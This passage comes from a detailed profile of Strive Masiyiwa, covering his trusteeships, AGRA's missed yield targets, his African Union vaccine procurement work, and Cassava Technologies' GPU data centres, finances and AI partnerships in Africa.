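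The Gates Foundation appointment is probably the most influential of these positions, given how much money the foundation gives away. The Gates Foundation (2022) named him as a trustee on 26 January 2022, along with the economist Minouche Shafik, the philanthropy adviser Thomas Tierney and the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman. They joined the co-chairs, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates. The foundation promised "independent and diverse perspectives". Devex's *Gates Foundation announces new and relatively small board of trustees* cast doubt on this because the newcomers' careers in global institutions did not suggest markedly different views. That seems fair in Masiyiwa's case, since he had already spent years running an organisation the foundation had helped create.

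As of 2026, he is also a trustee of the National Geographic Society. The society's announcement of his election mentioned a 2017 award and described him as chairman of AGRA, a post he left in 2019, so he was elected between those years. The society's web pages are not a reliable guide to his other positions. In July 2026, its *Board of Trustees* page still listed him as a member of the Unilever board, two years after he left it.

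Masiyiwa holds advisory seats at Bank of America, Stanford University and the Bloomberg New Economy Forum. The World Economic Forum's *Strive Masiyiwa* correctly lists these separately from his directorships. He has also advised the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and a human rights institute at New York University.

Masiyiwa more recently joined a global commission on AI, according to AI for Good's *Commissioner — Strive Masiyiwa*. The commission was set up under the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, and its chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. The ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond* reports that commissioners called for urgent action on trust and on equitable access to AI at their first meeting in July 2026. Masiyiwa has a commercial interest in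 equitable access because Cassava sells AI computing in Africa.

### AGRA and its critics

Masiyiwa succeeded Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, as chairman of AGRA, the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, and stepped down in 2019. AGRA tries to raise small farmers' incomes by getting them to plant improved seed with fertiliser and sell the surplus. It supports seed companies, local shops that stock the seed and fertiliser, and governments that want to change their farm policies. The Rockefeller and Gates foundations launched it in 2006, when Masiyiwa was already a Rockefeller trustee. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences counts him as a co-founder, along with Annan and the two foundations.

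For part of that time Masiyiwa was on the boards of both AGRA and one of its main funders. He therefore shared responsibility for AGRA's performance while helping to govern a foundation that had to decide whether AGRA deserved more money. Such overlaps are common in philanthropy, and his biographies list both positions.

AGRA aimed to double yields and incomes for 30 million farming households by 2020. The National Geographic Society's announcement gives a weaker goal, to "improve" food security and incomes for the same number by 2021.

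Timothy Wise, a researcher at Tufts University, checked the original target in *Failing Africa's Farmers* (2020). AGRA would not give him its internal monitoring data, so he used national statistics for its 13 main countries to compare the years around AGRA's launch with the period 12 years later. Yields of staple crops had risen by 18 per cent, or about 1.4 per cent a year. Doubling them in 12 years would have taken about 6 per cent a year. Wise also found that the number of undernourished people in these countries had risen by 30 per cent.

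The yield figure is the more damaging of the two. Populations in this part of Africa grow by roughly 2.5 to 3 per cent a year, or a third or more over 12 years, so the undernourished share may have fallen slightly even as the number of undernourished people rose.

AGRA rejected the study, complaining that Wise had not put it through peer review or asked AGRA to comment on the findings. Wise's figures also cannot isolate AGRA's effect, because national averages include millions of farmers it never reached and reflect droughts, wars and governments' own fertiliser subsidies. But AGRA had promised a change large enough to show up in national statistics, and it held the data that could have settled the matter.

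A later evaluation is harder for AGRA to dismiss because AGRA's own donors commissioned it. Mathematica, an American research company, assessed AGRA's 2017–2021 strategy and reported in 2022. By then AGRA had reduced its target to improving incomes and food security for 9 million smallholders. Mathematica found that AGRA had missed this target, although its programmes had reached more than 10 million of them. It was more positive about AGRA's work on government policy.

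A board's job includes approving the strategy, setting credible targets and making sure that somebody measures the results. Under Masiyiwa, AGRA kept a target that it was nowhere near meeting and did not publish the evidence outsiders needed to judge its progress. He can reasonably be asked about both. As chairman, though, he did not control the rain or a finance ministry's subsidy budget, and he did not run the programmes from day to day. The period Wise studied also starts before Masiyiwa took over, and the period Mathematica studied ends two years after he left. In 2019, the year before Wise's study, the World Food Prize organisation gave him its Borlaug medallion for his work at AGRA.

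### The African Union's Covid-19 envoy

In May 2020 Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president and that year's chairman of the African Union, made Masiyiwa a special envoy for the pandemic. The Gates Foundation's *Strive Masiyiwa* describes the job as coordinating private-sector efforts to buy medical supplies, and he also led the union's team for acquiring vaccines. He held the post until early 2022.

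He had done something similar during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 2014 the African Union asked him to rally support from business, and he told an audience at New York University that the companies had helped send 850 doctors and nurses and had raised donations by text message from 100 million people. NYU Law's *Entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa discusses intersection of business, human rights, and philanthropy* reports these figures without checking them. At least one number in the talk was wrong. Masiyiwa said Ebola had killed 27,000 people by then, which is close to the number of cases, but the World Health Organization counted about 11,000 deaths in the whole epidemic.

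In 2020, manufacturers were selling first to governments that could order tens of millions of doses and pay in advance. Most African countries were small customers without much cash, so Masiyiwa arranged for them to buy together. That June, his team opened an online marketplace where governments could order masks, tests and other equipment from vetted suppliers and combine their orders.

Vaccines needed a more complex arrangement because someone had to commit the money before the countries had raised it. The African Export-Import Bank, a development bank in Cairo, offered manufacturers guarantees of up to US$2 billion. The African Union's purchasing trust could then sign one large contract and divide the doses among member states. Each country could pay for its share from its own funds or with a loan repaid over several years. UNICEF, which already delivered vaccines across the continent,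 handled the transport.

The main contract came in March 2021, when Johnson & Johnson agreed to supply 220 million doses, with an option for another 180 million. People needed only one dose of this vaccine, so the full 400 million would have covered a little under a third of Africa's population. Regular deliveries began that August, with 6.4 million doses planned for the first month and nearly 50 million by the end of the year. That was less than a quarter of the firm order, and many rich countries were giving third doses by then.

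In mid-2021 Masiyiwa called the global distribution of vaccines deliberately unfair, and compared rich countries to wealthy villagers who seize the baker during a shortage and make everyone else come to them for bread. In July he complained that European factories had not sent Africa a single dose. He also accused COVAX, the international scheme meant to supply poorer countries, of failing to tell African governments that its donors had not paid what they had pledged.

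Much of Masiyiwa's complaint was justified, since rich countries had ordered far more doses than they had people. But it leaves out COVAX's heavy reliance on one Indian manufacturer. India halted vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 when its own epidemic got out of control.

His complaint about Europe gained stronger support in August 2021, when it emerged that Aspen, a South African company that bottled the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, was shipping millions of doses to Europe while most South Africans were unvaccinated. After talks between Ramaphosa and the European Commission, Masiyiwa announced in September that Aspen's output would stay in Africa and that Europe would send doses back.

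The vaccine shortage did not last. The African Union agreed in October 2021 to buy up to 110 million doses from Moderna, but by the following spring it had declined its option on the last part of the order because countries were struggling to use the vaccines they already had. Pooled buying got African governments a contract that few could have obtained alone, but it could not give them priority over other buyers, and the late doses were much less useful than they would have been in early 2021.

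After leaving the post, Masiyiwa became an adviser to African presidents on food security for their summit with the United States in December 2022.

### Philanthropy, honours and wealth

Masiyiwa and his wife, Tsitsi, fund scholarships for orphaned, poor and gifted children through the Higherlife Foundation, which she runs with their eldest daughter. They have also signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of their wealth. Published totals for the scholarships differ widely. In 2017, NYU Law reported more than 40,000 students, and soon afterwards the National Geographic Society reported 250,000 children over two decades. The World Economic Forum gives a total of 300,000 scholarships, and AI for Good gives 400,000. The first figure seems to count students supported at one time, while the others seem to count everyone supported since the start. Growth may explain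 the differences among the other three, but all the totals appear in biographies or reports of his talks rather than audited accounts.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Masiyiwa an international honorary member in 2023. Nelson Mandela University in South Africa gave him an honorary doctorate in 2017, and Princeton University gave him another on 26 May 2026 (*Princeton awards six honorary degrees during 2026 Commencement*, 2026). TIME magazine put him on its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Sources disagree about which years he appeared on Fortune's list of the world's greatest leaders. The National Geographic Society gives 2014 and 2017, while the Rockefeller Foundation gives 2017 and 2021.

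Biographies also disagree about when he became the first black billionaire on the Sunday Times Rich List, an annual ranking of Britain's wealthiest people. The newspaper had already included him as a billionaire in 2021. Some biographies give the date as October 2024 and his fortune as US$3.1 billion, but the newspaper publishes the list in May and values fortunes in pounds. Forbes put his wealth at US$2.2 billion in 2026. These estimates are rough because most of what he owns is in private companies, which have no share price.

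## Cassava Technologies and its AI data centres

Masiyiwa's group created Cassava Technologies in 2021 to hold most of its businesses outside mobile telephony. These included Liquid's fibre network, Africa Data Centres, a payments company called Sasai, a cloud business and a renewable power company. The mobile networks in Zimbabwe, Burundi and Lesotho stayed under the Econet name, as did the investment in Mascom in Botswana. In Econet Group's launch announcement, which did not mention AI, Masiyiwa said he wanted technology to be as accessible in Africa as cassava fufu, a staple food.

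TechCentral reported at the time that Masiyiwa would be executive chairman and Hardy Pemhiwa chief executive. A chairman normally leads the board that supervises the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day, but an executive chairman also takes part in management. In public, Masiyiwa gives the big speeches and talks about his dealings with Nvidia's founder, while Pemhiwa tends to explain budgets and timetables. Pemhiwa is hardly independent of Masiyiwa, who controls Cassava, according to Semafor. Pemhiwa has also been managing director of Econet Group, the parent company, according to the Milken Institute's *Hardy Pemhiwa*.

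Outside investors own part of the company. In December 2024 the US government's development finance agency, the Finnish state investor Finnfund and Google invested a combined US$90 million, according to Finnfund's *Cassava Technologies receives USD 90 million equity investment for expanding digital infrastructure* (2024). The US$310 million reported in some headlines includes a US$220 million refinancing of Liquid's debt, as Data Center Dynamics explained. Nvidia bought a stake in October 2025 for an undisclosed sum. TechCabal's *NVIDIA invests in Cassava Technologies to tap Africa’s fast-growing digital economy* lists the other shareholders, including the World Bank's private-sector arm, Britain's development investor and a fund of the African Export-Import Bank, which had backed Masiyiwa's vaccine purchases. Many of these investors are public bodies with a mandate to develop poorer economies,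 so they are not investing purely for profit.

Cassava already had much of what an AI business needs. AI chips need buildings with a large power supply, strong cooling and fast connections, and the company had two data centres in Johannesburg and one in Cape Town. Liquid's fibre linked them to business customers in other countries. In a Bloomberg interview that TechCentral (2025) republished, Pemhiwa compared buying AI chips to laying fibre. Both require most of the spending upfront, but a cable can earn money for decades, while a chip goes out of date in a few years.

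### How renting a GPU works

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed it to draw images, which requires working out the colour of millions of dots at the same time. An AI model is a huge set of numbers, and running it mostly means multiplying and adding them, so GPUs suit this work well.

The chip also needs enough memory to hold the model. Cassava's machine in Cape Town uses the Nvidia H200, which has 141 GB of memory. A model of 70 billion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. That leaves almost no room for the user's question, so larger models run on several linked chips.

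Few companies need such chips around the clock, so Cassava rents them out. A customer reserves GPUs for a period, sends data and software to the data centre over the network, and gets the results back the same way. Cassava pays for the chips, electricity and repairs. Customers who only want to use a finished model can instead pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes.

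Cassava has to keep the chips rented to make money. Suppose a GPU costs US$60,000 and earns money for four years. If customers rent it every hour, Cassava must charge US$1.71 an hour to recover the purchase price. If they rent it half the time, it must charge US$3.42. Neither figure includes electricity, staff or interest.

### The Nvidia agreement and the Cape Town machine

In March 2025 Cassava announced that it would build "Africa's first AI factory". "AI factory" is Nvidia's term for a data centre built to train and run AI models. In *Cassava to upgrade its data centres with NVIDIA supercomputers* (2025), the company promised the first machines in South Africa by June, with Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria to follow. A few weeks later Pemhiwa told Bloomberg that Cassava would install 3,000 GPUs in South Africa by June and 12,000 across the continent over three to four years, and might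 invest up to US$720 million.

Masiyiwa made it sound much further along in a speech in Cape Town on 11 November 2025. He said Nvidia had told him that Africa had only 80 of the company's GPUs. (This must mean data-centre GPUs, since ordinary gaming computers also contain Nvidia GPUs.) "I said to Mr Huang, I wanted 12 000," he recalled, referring to Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang. *Cassava's Cape-based AI factory makes headway* (Mzekandaba, 2025) reports that he said Cassava was distributing the 12,000 GPUs across five sites and that they were "already here", after about 28 shipments by air.

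He may have meant only the chips for Cape Town. Brainstorm's *Bringing AI to Africa* (2025) gives that site's share as 3,000. In May 2026 Cassava was still preparing to switch the machine on, and Ziaad Suleman, who heads the company in South Africa and Botswana, described 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs as an "aspiration". He told ITWeb that Cassava would announce later which countries would get AI factories, depending on demand, investment and capacity.

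The best independent evidence of what Cassava has installed comes from TOP500 (2026), a ranking of the world's most powerful computers, which placed the Cape Town machine 36th in June 2026. The entry lists 285,696 processing cores but not the number of GPUs, which can be calculated from the core count. Each server of this type has eight H200 GPUs with 132 cores each and two ordinary processors with 48 cores each, or 1,152 cores in all, so the machine has 248 servers and 1,984 GPUs. Boyd Chislett, the head of Africa Data Centres, gave nearly the same figure, "more than 2,000", in November 2026, according to *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (Bannier, 2026).

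Cassava opened its first AI factory about a year late, with roughly two thirds of the chips it had planned for the site, but the supercomputer there is still powerful. Masiyiwa named it Mufungi, Shona for "one who thinks", and by October it was serving African and foreign customers, according to DailyNews' *Cassava supercomputer ranked 36th on TOP500 list* (2026).

Cassava's AI factory was probably not Africa's first. ITWeb reports that the computer maker Dell launched one in South Africa with Nvidia in 2024, and that the local technology group Altron opened another in October 2025. "AI factory" is a marketing term, and the Dell and Altron sites may be much smaller than Cassava's.

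Local coverage often doesn't distinguish between the GPUs Cassava plans to install and those it has installed. New Zimbabwe's *Masiyiwa’s Cassava taps Silicon Valley’s Graphiant to secure African networks* (November 2026) describes Cassava as deploying 12,000 GPUs in five countries. The actual position that month is set out below.

| Country | Running | Planned or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | About 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town | A second AI factory in Johannesburg, with space for 20 MW |
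| Egypt | None | A joint venture agreed in September 2026, with 20 MW at first |
| Kenya | None announced | Part of the five-country plan |
| Nigeria | None announced | Part of the five-country plan |
| Morocco | None announced | Part of the five-country plan |

### What US$720 million would buy

The US$720 million budget for 12,000 GPUs works out to US$60,000 per GPU. Bloomberg did not break the total down, but it put the price of a single GPU at US$45,000 to US$60,000, so the total may simply be the top price multiplied by the number of chips. If so, the budget includes nothing for buildings, power lines or cooling. At US$45,000 each, the chips would cost US$540 million, leaving US$180 million for everything else. At the same prices, the GPUs in Cape Town cost between US$90 million and US$120 million.

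Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so 12,000 of them would draw up to 8.4 MW, not counting the rest of each server. TOP500 lists a similar H200 machine that drew 1,658 kW during its test. Its core count implies 1,536 GPUs, or about 1.08 kW for each GPU and its share of the server. At that rate, the Cape Town machine needs about 2 MW and 12,000 GPUs would need about 13 MW, not counting the building's cooling.

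Chislett's estimate is much higher. He said the 40,000 GPUs Cassava hopes to have by 2030 would need more than 100 MW, or at least 2.5 kW each. At that rate, 12,000 GPUs would need at least 30 MW. His figure is probably safer for planning. Newer chips draw more power than the H200, and a data centre has to allow for cooling and spare capacity.

Electricity is a constraint in South Africa, where the grid has often run short. Some competitors have built their own supply. Amazon invested in a 10 MW solar plant in the Northern Cape in 2021, and the data centre company Teraco built a 120 MW one in the Free State, according to the University of Cape Town's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa’s AI factories*. Both companies send the power to their data centres over the public grid.

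### Egypt and the search for another billion

On 8 September 2026 Cassava, Vodafone Business and the Egyptian engineering company Elsewedy Electric agreed to set up Africa Data Centres Egypt at a cost of US$1 billion. Vodafone will bring cloud services and business customers, Cassava will run the data centres and rent out the GPUs, and Elsewedy will handle power and construction (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). The companies had only signed agreements to build the facility, although Cassava's press release, *Launch of Egypt's First National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Factory*, suggests that it had already opened.

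The venture will start with 20 MW in its first three years and might grow to 200 MW, according to the Egyptian newspaper Ahram Online, cited in New Zimbabwe's *Strive Masiyiwa’s Cassava joins Vodafone in $1 billion Egypt data-centre* (2026). By Chislett's ratio, 20 MW is enough for about 8,000 GPUs, but ordinary data centre customers will presumably use some of it. It is unclear whether the US$1 billion pays for only the first 20 MW or also for some of the later growth.

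Vodafone Egypt will own about 30 per cent of the venture, according to *Vodacom eyes SA and Kenya for AI data centre hubs after Egypt* (McLeod, 2026). Vodafone Egypt belongs to Vodacom, Econet's old opponent in Nigeria. Vodacom also wants AI data centres in South Africa and Kenya, two of the countries in Cassava's plan.

Cassava needs far more money for the rest. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that it was talking to investors in the Middle East and the United States about raising up to US$1 billion, mostly to buy Nvidia chips. Cassava declined to comment, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources warned that the talks might fail (Popa, 2026, *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*). Popa suggests that Gulf investors may want to spread their risk, since data centres there became targets during the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel.

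If Cassava spent the whole sum on chips at US$60,000 each, it could buy about 16,700. That would be enough to complete the original plan, but 40,000 GPUs would cost US$2.4 billion. The talks also cast doubt on Masiyiwa's claim that Cassava had already bought 12,000. It may have agreed to buy that many and paid for only some of them, or the new money may be for expansion beyond 12,000. Suleman avoided promising 40,000. "We have a strategy, we have an aspiration," he told Bannier, adding that the number would depend on customers' needs and new technology.

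### Selling other companies' models

Cassava also sells access to AI models. In 2025 it opened the Cassava AI Multi-Model Exchange (CAIMEx), a marketplace where developers can use several companies' models without having to run them. In October 2026 the company announced that CAIMEx would offer Nemotron on Cassava's own GPUs. Nemotron is a family of open Nvidia models, which anyone can download and adapt. Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* also describes a tool that saves customers money by reusing text the system has already processed, and security software that limits what AI agents can do inside a customer's systems.

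The other large deal is with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to DailyNews' *Cassava strengthens its African AI position with key Anthropic tie up* (2026), Anthropic chose Cassava as its reseller for Africa. Customers will use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. The article quotes Pemhiwa but nobody from Anthropic or Amazon, and it calls Anthropic's products "the Rolls-Royce of AI". Masiyiwa may still own shares in the newspaper's publisher. The deal is plausible, but the article is weak evidence for how exclusive or valuable it is.

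Bedrock runs on Amazon's computers. When a bank in Lagos buys access to Claude on Bedrock through Cassava, Cassava earns income as a reseller but does not run the model on its own GPUs.

### How sovereign is it?

Masiyiwa's argument for putting AI computing in Africa is mainly about access. In the March 2025 announcement, he called digital infrastructure a priority for the continent to benefit fully from the fourth industrial revolution. He said African companies and researchers had bold ideas and now "they don't have to look beyond Africa" for the computers to carry them out. He added that working with Nvidia would strengthen "the continent's digital independence".

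Neither that statement nor Mzekandaba's report of the November speech discusses AI's risks or regulation. But a product announcement and a news story about one speech are weak evidence of Masiyiwa's views on either subject. It was Suleman who told ITWeb that the AI factories would create jobs, as developers hired people to build products on them. Liquid had just offered its South African staff voluntary severance to fit what he called a new business model.

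The access argument is stronger than the independence argument. Nvidia designs the chips and owns part of Cassava. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, another American company, made the Cape Town servers. The Claude and Nemotron models are also American, and Cassava is headquartered in London. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have limited sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including Africa. It dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but a later administration could issue another.

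Cassava can reasonably reply that Africans don't need to make every part of AI to control how they use it. Ahmed El Beheiry, its chief technology and AI officer, says the company wants African businesses to be architects of technology as well as consumers. In Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*, he promises support for Swahili first and then for languages such as Zulu and Afrikaans. Open models help his case because Cassava could keep running its copy of Nemotron, and customers could keep the versions they had adapted, even if Nvidia stopped publishing it. The Claude service, however, would stop if Anthropic or Amazon ended the deal.

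Local hosting also has practical benefits, but they depend on where the customer is. South African law allows companies to send personal information abroad only under certain conditions, so a hospital in Durban may find it simpler to use a computer in Cape Town than one in Virginia. A hospital in Nairobi would be sending its data abroad in either case. Africa has more than 50 countries with their own laws, so keeping data within Africa's borders, as Cassava often puts it, does not necessarily keep it under the laws of the customer's country. Sovereign AI usually means AI that runs on computers inside a country and under its laws, and Cassava can offer that only to South Africans until it opens AI factories in other countries.

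The gain in speed is modest for most uses. A signal in fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a 20,000 km round trip to Europe takes about a tenth of a second. People would notice that delay in a voice conversation, but not while waiting several seconds for a chatbot to write an answer.

Cassava had not announced its prices by December 2025, according to Brainstorm, so it is unclear whether local computing is cheaper. Because Cassava buys its chips in dollars, it has the same currency mismatch as Liquid.

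### Customers and competitors

In 2025 Brainstorm found little evidence that African data centres were running many AI workloads. It cited a survey by Zindi, a network of 11,000 African data scientists, in which only 1 per cent had GPUs on site. Another 4 per cent could pay only US$1,000 a month to rent them, enough for two hours a day on an outdated Nvidia chip. The remaining 95 per cent worked on laptops without GPUs or used Google's Colab service.

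Zindi is a partner of Cassava, and the price in its survey looks odd. Two hours a day for US$1,000 a month is almost US$17 an hour, far more than it normally costs to rent a single chip of that age, so the price may be for a server with several chips. A larger problem is that the survey measures need rather than ability to pay. People who cannot afford a GPU in an American data centre will not rent one in Cape Town unless it is much cheaper or somebody else pays. The Rockefeller Foundation, where Masiyiwa was once a trustee, says it has arranged computing time on Cassava's machines for some of the organisations it funds in eight African countries (Rockefeller Foundation, 2025).

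Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that the Cape Town machine was running at full capacity, and Vinay Hiralall, the commercial head of Cassava's cloud business, told Bannier this had happened sooner than expected. This is good for Cassava's finances but weaker evidence of African demand, because Pemhiwa said in 2025 that Cassava could sell spare capacity to Nvidia's cloud customers anywhere in the world. Cassava has not said how much of the machine foreign customers use.

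Cassava is well ahead of its smaller local competitors. In August 2026, four companies began installing just over 400 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa for what they described as Africa's most powerful AI cloud, according to tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026). Cassava's machine had about five times as many GPUs. The University of Cape Town is also building a public alternative, a GPU cluster for African scientists funded by British and Canadian aid.

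MTN and the American cloud companies are more serious rivals. MTN, once a prospective investor in Econet, has formed a data centre venture with an investor from the United Arab Emirates and plans sites in South Africa and Nigeria. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are also investing in Africa. They can spend far more than Cassava and already sell cloud services to many of the same businesses. Cassava also depends on two of them. Google is a shareholder, and Amazon supplies the platform for Cassava's Claude sales.
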